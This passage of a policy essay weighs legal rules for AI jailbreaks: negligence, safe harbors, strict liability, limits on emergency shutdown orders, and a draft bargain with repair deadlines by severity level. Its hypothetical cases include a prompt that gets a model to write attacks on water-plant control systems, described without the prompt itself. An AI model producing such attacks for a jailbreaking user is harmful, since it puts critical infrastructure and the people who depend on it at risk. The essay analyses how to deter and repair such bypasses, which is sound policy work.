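The doctrine fits an agent that breaks into a company nobody told it to attack, but it is harder to apply to a jailbreak. A model that writes ransomware for a persistent user has done something that would be criminal in a person, so on one reading almost every harmful jailbreak would go to a jury. Critics could fairly call that strict liability in practice, because companies often settle cases that might reach a jury. But nobody can legitimately expect a model to withstand three weeks of attacks by a skilled team. A sensible court would let a jury infer negligence when a prompt that had been public for months still worked, and would ask for more evidence when the attack was new and difficult.

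Ramakrishnan acknowledges that under a negligence rule, fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society depends on developers to find them. He calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and wants government or neutral experts to check safeguards before harm occurs.

In September, Senate negotiators were debating a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That power would address one criticism of negligence, that courts examine a company's safeguards only after somebody has been hurt.

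The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on the draft's wording, companies might no longer have to follow California's and New York's reporting rules and could face only a general duty that no court has yet interpreted. That would leave anyone who wants to learn about bypasses worse off.

### Protection in return for disclosure or certification

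Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from lawsuits over mistakes their products make when doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals use them at work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model's tests and limits, along with the specification that guides its behavior, and update those documents within 30 days of discovering a new way the model can fail. Reckless developers would get no protection. The bill does not seem to have left committee.

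The argument for it is that a professional who knows a tool's weaknesses can guard against them. That reasoning hardly applies to a bypass, since the person who jailbreaks a model to hurt someone is not a professional relying on it in good faith. Disclosure also does not improve a safeguard. A company could disclose that its biology classifier can be bypassed in ten minutes and still qualify.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defense against lawsuits over injury and property damage. Supporters thought private experts could update standards faster than a legislature. The version California enacted in 2026 sets up a system of recognized auditors, and it is unclear whether it keeps any of that legal protection.

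Critics of safe harbors have three main complaints, and the first is that lists of procedures go out of date. Ohio's 2018 data breach law addresses this problem. It lets a company defend itself by showing that it followed a recognized security framework, and gives it a year to catch up when the framework changes. A year is a long time for jailbreaks, though it may be reasonable for firewalls. Anthropic's classifiers became far cheaper to run in about a year, so a list that excused companies from using them because of the expense would have been outdated almost as soon as it took effect.

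Industry can also capture the people who write the list or check compliance. Hawley complained at the September hearing that AI executives ask for regulation but want to write it themselves, LaCasse reports. A certifier that depends on AI companies for its fees has a reason to be lenient. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, provides good evidence that a government can reduce this problem. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

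The hardest complaint to answer is that companies can satisfy safety rules with paperwork. Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, notes that some people favor product liability because it leaves companies less tempted to follow safety procedures just for show. A regulator can easily confirm that a company hired testers, but it is much harder to tell whether the company wanted them to find problems.

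### Strict liability with a way out

Mackenzie Arnold, then at the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, suggested combining strict liability with a safe harbor. Arnold asked Congress to consider making developers strictly liable for the harm that malicious users do with stolen model weights. The suggestion did not cover jailbreaks.

If strict liability covered only stolen weights, a developer could avoid it by publishing its weights, because "what has been published openly can’t be stolen." Arnold would therefore extend strict liability to published weights. But open publication is a major source of innovation, and even very careful companies sometimes get robbed, so Congress could let developers apply for a safe harbor or limit strict liability to the largest companies.

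Developers would have to apply for this safe harbor, so an official would presumably review their security before granting protection and could refuse it. Under an ordinary safe harbor, a company follows a list of requirements and claims protection later, when something has gone wrong. Advance review makes empty paperwork less likely to succeed, but it requires officials who can judge the security of an advanced AI model, and it gives them considerable power over applicants. Arnold does not say what a developer would have to do to qualify.

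The idea carries over to bypasses fairly well. The same loophole would certainly appear if a law made companies pay for jailbreaks of the models they host but exempted downloadable ones, because a company could avoid paying by making its model downloadable. However, theft of a leading model's weights is rare, while users get past safeguards all the time, so an official could approve a provider's methods once per model but could not review each bypass.

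Arnold also recommends duties to monitor models after release, report harm and repair or withdraw models that remain dangerous. Another recommendation would limit a large developer's ability to pass its liability to a small customer by contract, which would help the startup with the chemistry assistant.

### A statute in place of emergency orders

None of these liability rules would have prevented the June order, because Commerce acted without finding a violation. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, proposes rules for future cases. The government would first disclose the jailbreak to the company in confidence, as researchers do with software flaws, and give it a fixed period to repair its safeguards. Officials would escalate only if the repair failed, and they would try narrower steps, such as blocking one type of request or limiting the model to vetted users,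 before ordering a complete shutdown. The company would get written notice, a chance to respond and a right to appeal.

Maldonado would make an exception for a credible risk of catastrophe. The exception is necessary, but it needs limits because people would dispute when it applies. Officials in June plainly thought they were facing a serious risk. Medical device law offers a useful model. The Food and Drug Administration can order a company to stop distributing a dangerous device immediately, but must offer the company a hearing within ten days. Under a similar rule, Commerce could still have acted on June 12, but it would have had to present its evidence by June 22. The actual talks lasted until June 30 and produced no public explanation.

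Under the proposal's most demanding rule, the government could restrict an American model that runs on its provider's servers only after showing that open or foreign models do not already offer the dangerous capability. The June order might well have failed this test, given Anthropic's comparison with other models. Officials would object that the next bypass might unlock more of the model's dangerous capabilities. A statute could meet that objection by letting them rely on evidence that the same technique works on harder tasks. Skilled testers could look for such evidence within days.

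Maldonado overstates what the return of Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted institutions shows. She says it proves that a narrower remedy was available all along, but the jailbreak affected Fable 5, and vetting Mythos 5's users did not strengthen Fable 5's safeguards.

The Senate negotiators' draft has a more traditional protection. According to Rozen, federal courts would be involved if the government wanted to block a model's release. Courts usually act more slowly than a cabinet secretary, though they do issue emergency orders within a day when the evidence is good.

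On October 9 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm or face unspecified consequences, Eastland reports. Providers cannot tell from the warning which jailbreaks count as incidents or what will happen if they report one.

### An illustrative safe harbor for bypasses

The following draft shows what a more careful bargain might look like. No legislature has proposed it. It would protect providers from most of a regulator's civil penalty for a bypass, but it would not stop injured people from suing or protect a company that helped the user on purpose. To qualify, a provider would have to do five things:

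1. Before release, it lets outside testers attack every dangerous category of request and repairs the serious weaknesses they find. The regulator picks the testers, and providers pay for them through a common fund.
2. After release, it checks every day that each safeguard is switched on, keeps its logs for a year and has staff read the most serious alerts within 24 hours.
3. It repairs bypasses by deadlines that depend on their severity.
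4. It reports them on a similar schedule.
5. It keeps a public address for reports of jailbreaks. The deadlines start when someone sends in an example that works, whether or not an employee has read it.

A provider that misses the deadline to repair a bypass loses its protection for any later use of it. If the provider hides a serious bypass, it loses protection for every bypass of the model for a year.

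The deadlines below use the CJS levels from Anthropic's draft severity scale. "Stopping" a technique can mean a crude measure, such as blocking a whole subject. The deadline for a lasting repair is 30 days in serious cases because Anthropic needed almost three weeks in June.

| Severity | Stop the technique | Lasting repair | Tell the regulator | Penalty if the provider did everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
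| CJS-0 | No deadline | No deadline | Yearly count | None |
| CJS-1 and CJS-2 | 14 days | 60 days | Quarterly summary | None |
| CJS-3 | 3 days | 30 days | 72 hours | 20% of the usual amount |
| CJS-4 | 24 hours | 30 days | 24 hours | 20% of the usual amount |

The remaining 20% of the penalty gives a provider some reason to do more than the list requires, but only if the usual penalty reflects the harm done. A fifth of an export penalty based on a $20 subscription would be too small to affect any provider's spending.

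Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, a security consultant sends a provider a prompt that makes its model write working attacks on the control systems of water plants. The prompt takes no skill to use and works almost every time. The provider reproduces the result that afternoon and scores it CJS-4. By early Tuesday it has told the regulator and blocked all questions about industrial control systems, including those from engineers at real water plants. Its logs show that someone used the prompt on Sunday to shut down a plant's pumps, which cost the owner $5 million. On day 19 the provider replaces the block with a classifier aimed at the technique, so the engineers can ask their questions again. If the usual penalty equals the harm, the provider pays $1 million instead of $5 million, and the plant's owner can still sue.

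Suppose instead that the consultant's email sits in a shared inbox for a week and the attack happens on Thursday. The 24 hours ended on Tuesday morning, so the provider pays the full $5 million, even if nobody had opened the email.

The student's web-shop prompt from the earlier severity example is a trivial case, and it still scores CJS-0 even if two million people have watched a video about it. The provider adds it to its yearly count. The draft lets the provider leave the prompt working because a block would inconvenience honest programmers without slowing down any attacker. A journalist could then truthfully report that the company knew about a jailbreak and did nothing. If someone later adapts the prompt to write new attacks, that counts as a new bypass, with its own score and deadlines.

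The draft is weakest where it relies on the score. The provider may have only hours to act, so it has to be the first to score a bypass, even though a low score saves it money and work. Amazon's jailbreak shows how widely assessments can differ. Anthropic's account of it implies a score of CJS-0 and no deadline, while officials wanted the model offline within 90 minutes. An independent panel could review scores later, but then a provider would not know on the day whether it was protected, and knowing that is the main attraction of a safe harbor. The scale also covers only hacking, and there seems to be no agreed equivalent for biology, where a mistake could do far more harm.

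The draft's reporting rule is also a problem. It calls for a provider to report its worst bypasses to the government within a day, and the government may respond by shutting the model down. Congress could promise that any suspension following a report would be narrow and come with a hearing within ten days. That would be more credible than promising never to suspend a model after a prompt report, because no government would keep that promise if the bypass could help start an epidemic.

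Developers of downloadable models could meet the testing condition but not the duties to monitor and repair, so they would need a separate rule that applied before they published a model.
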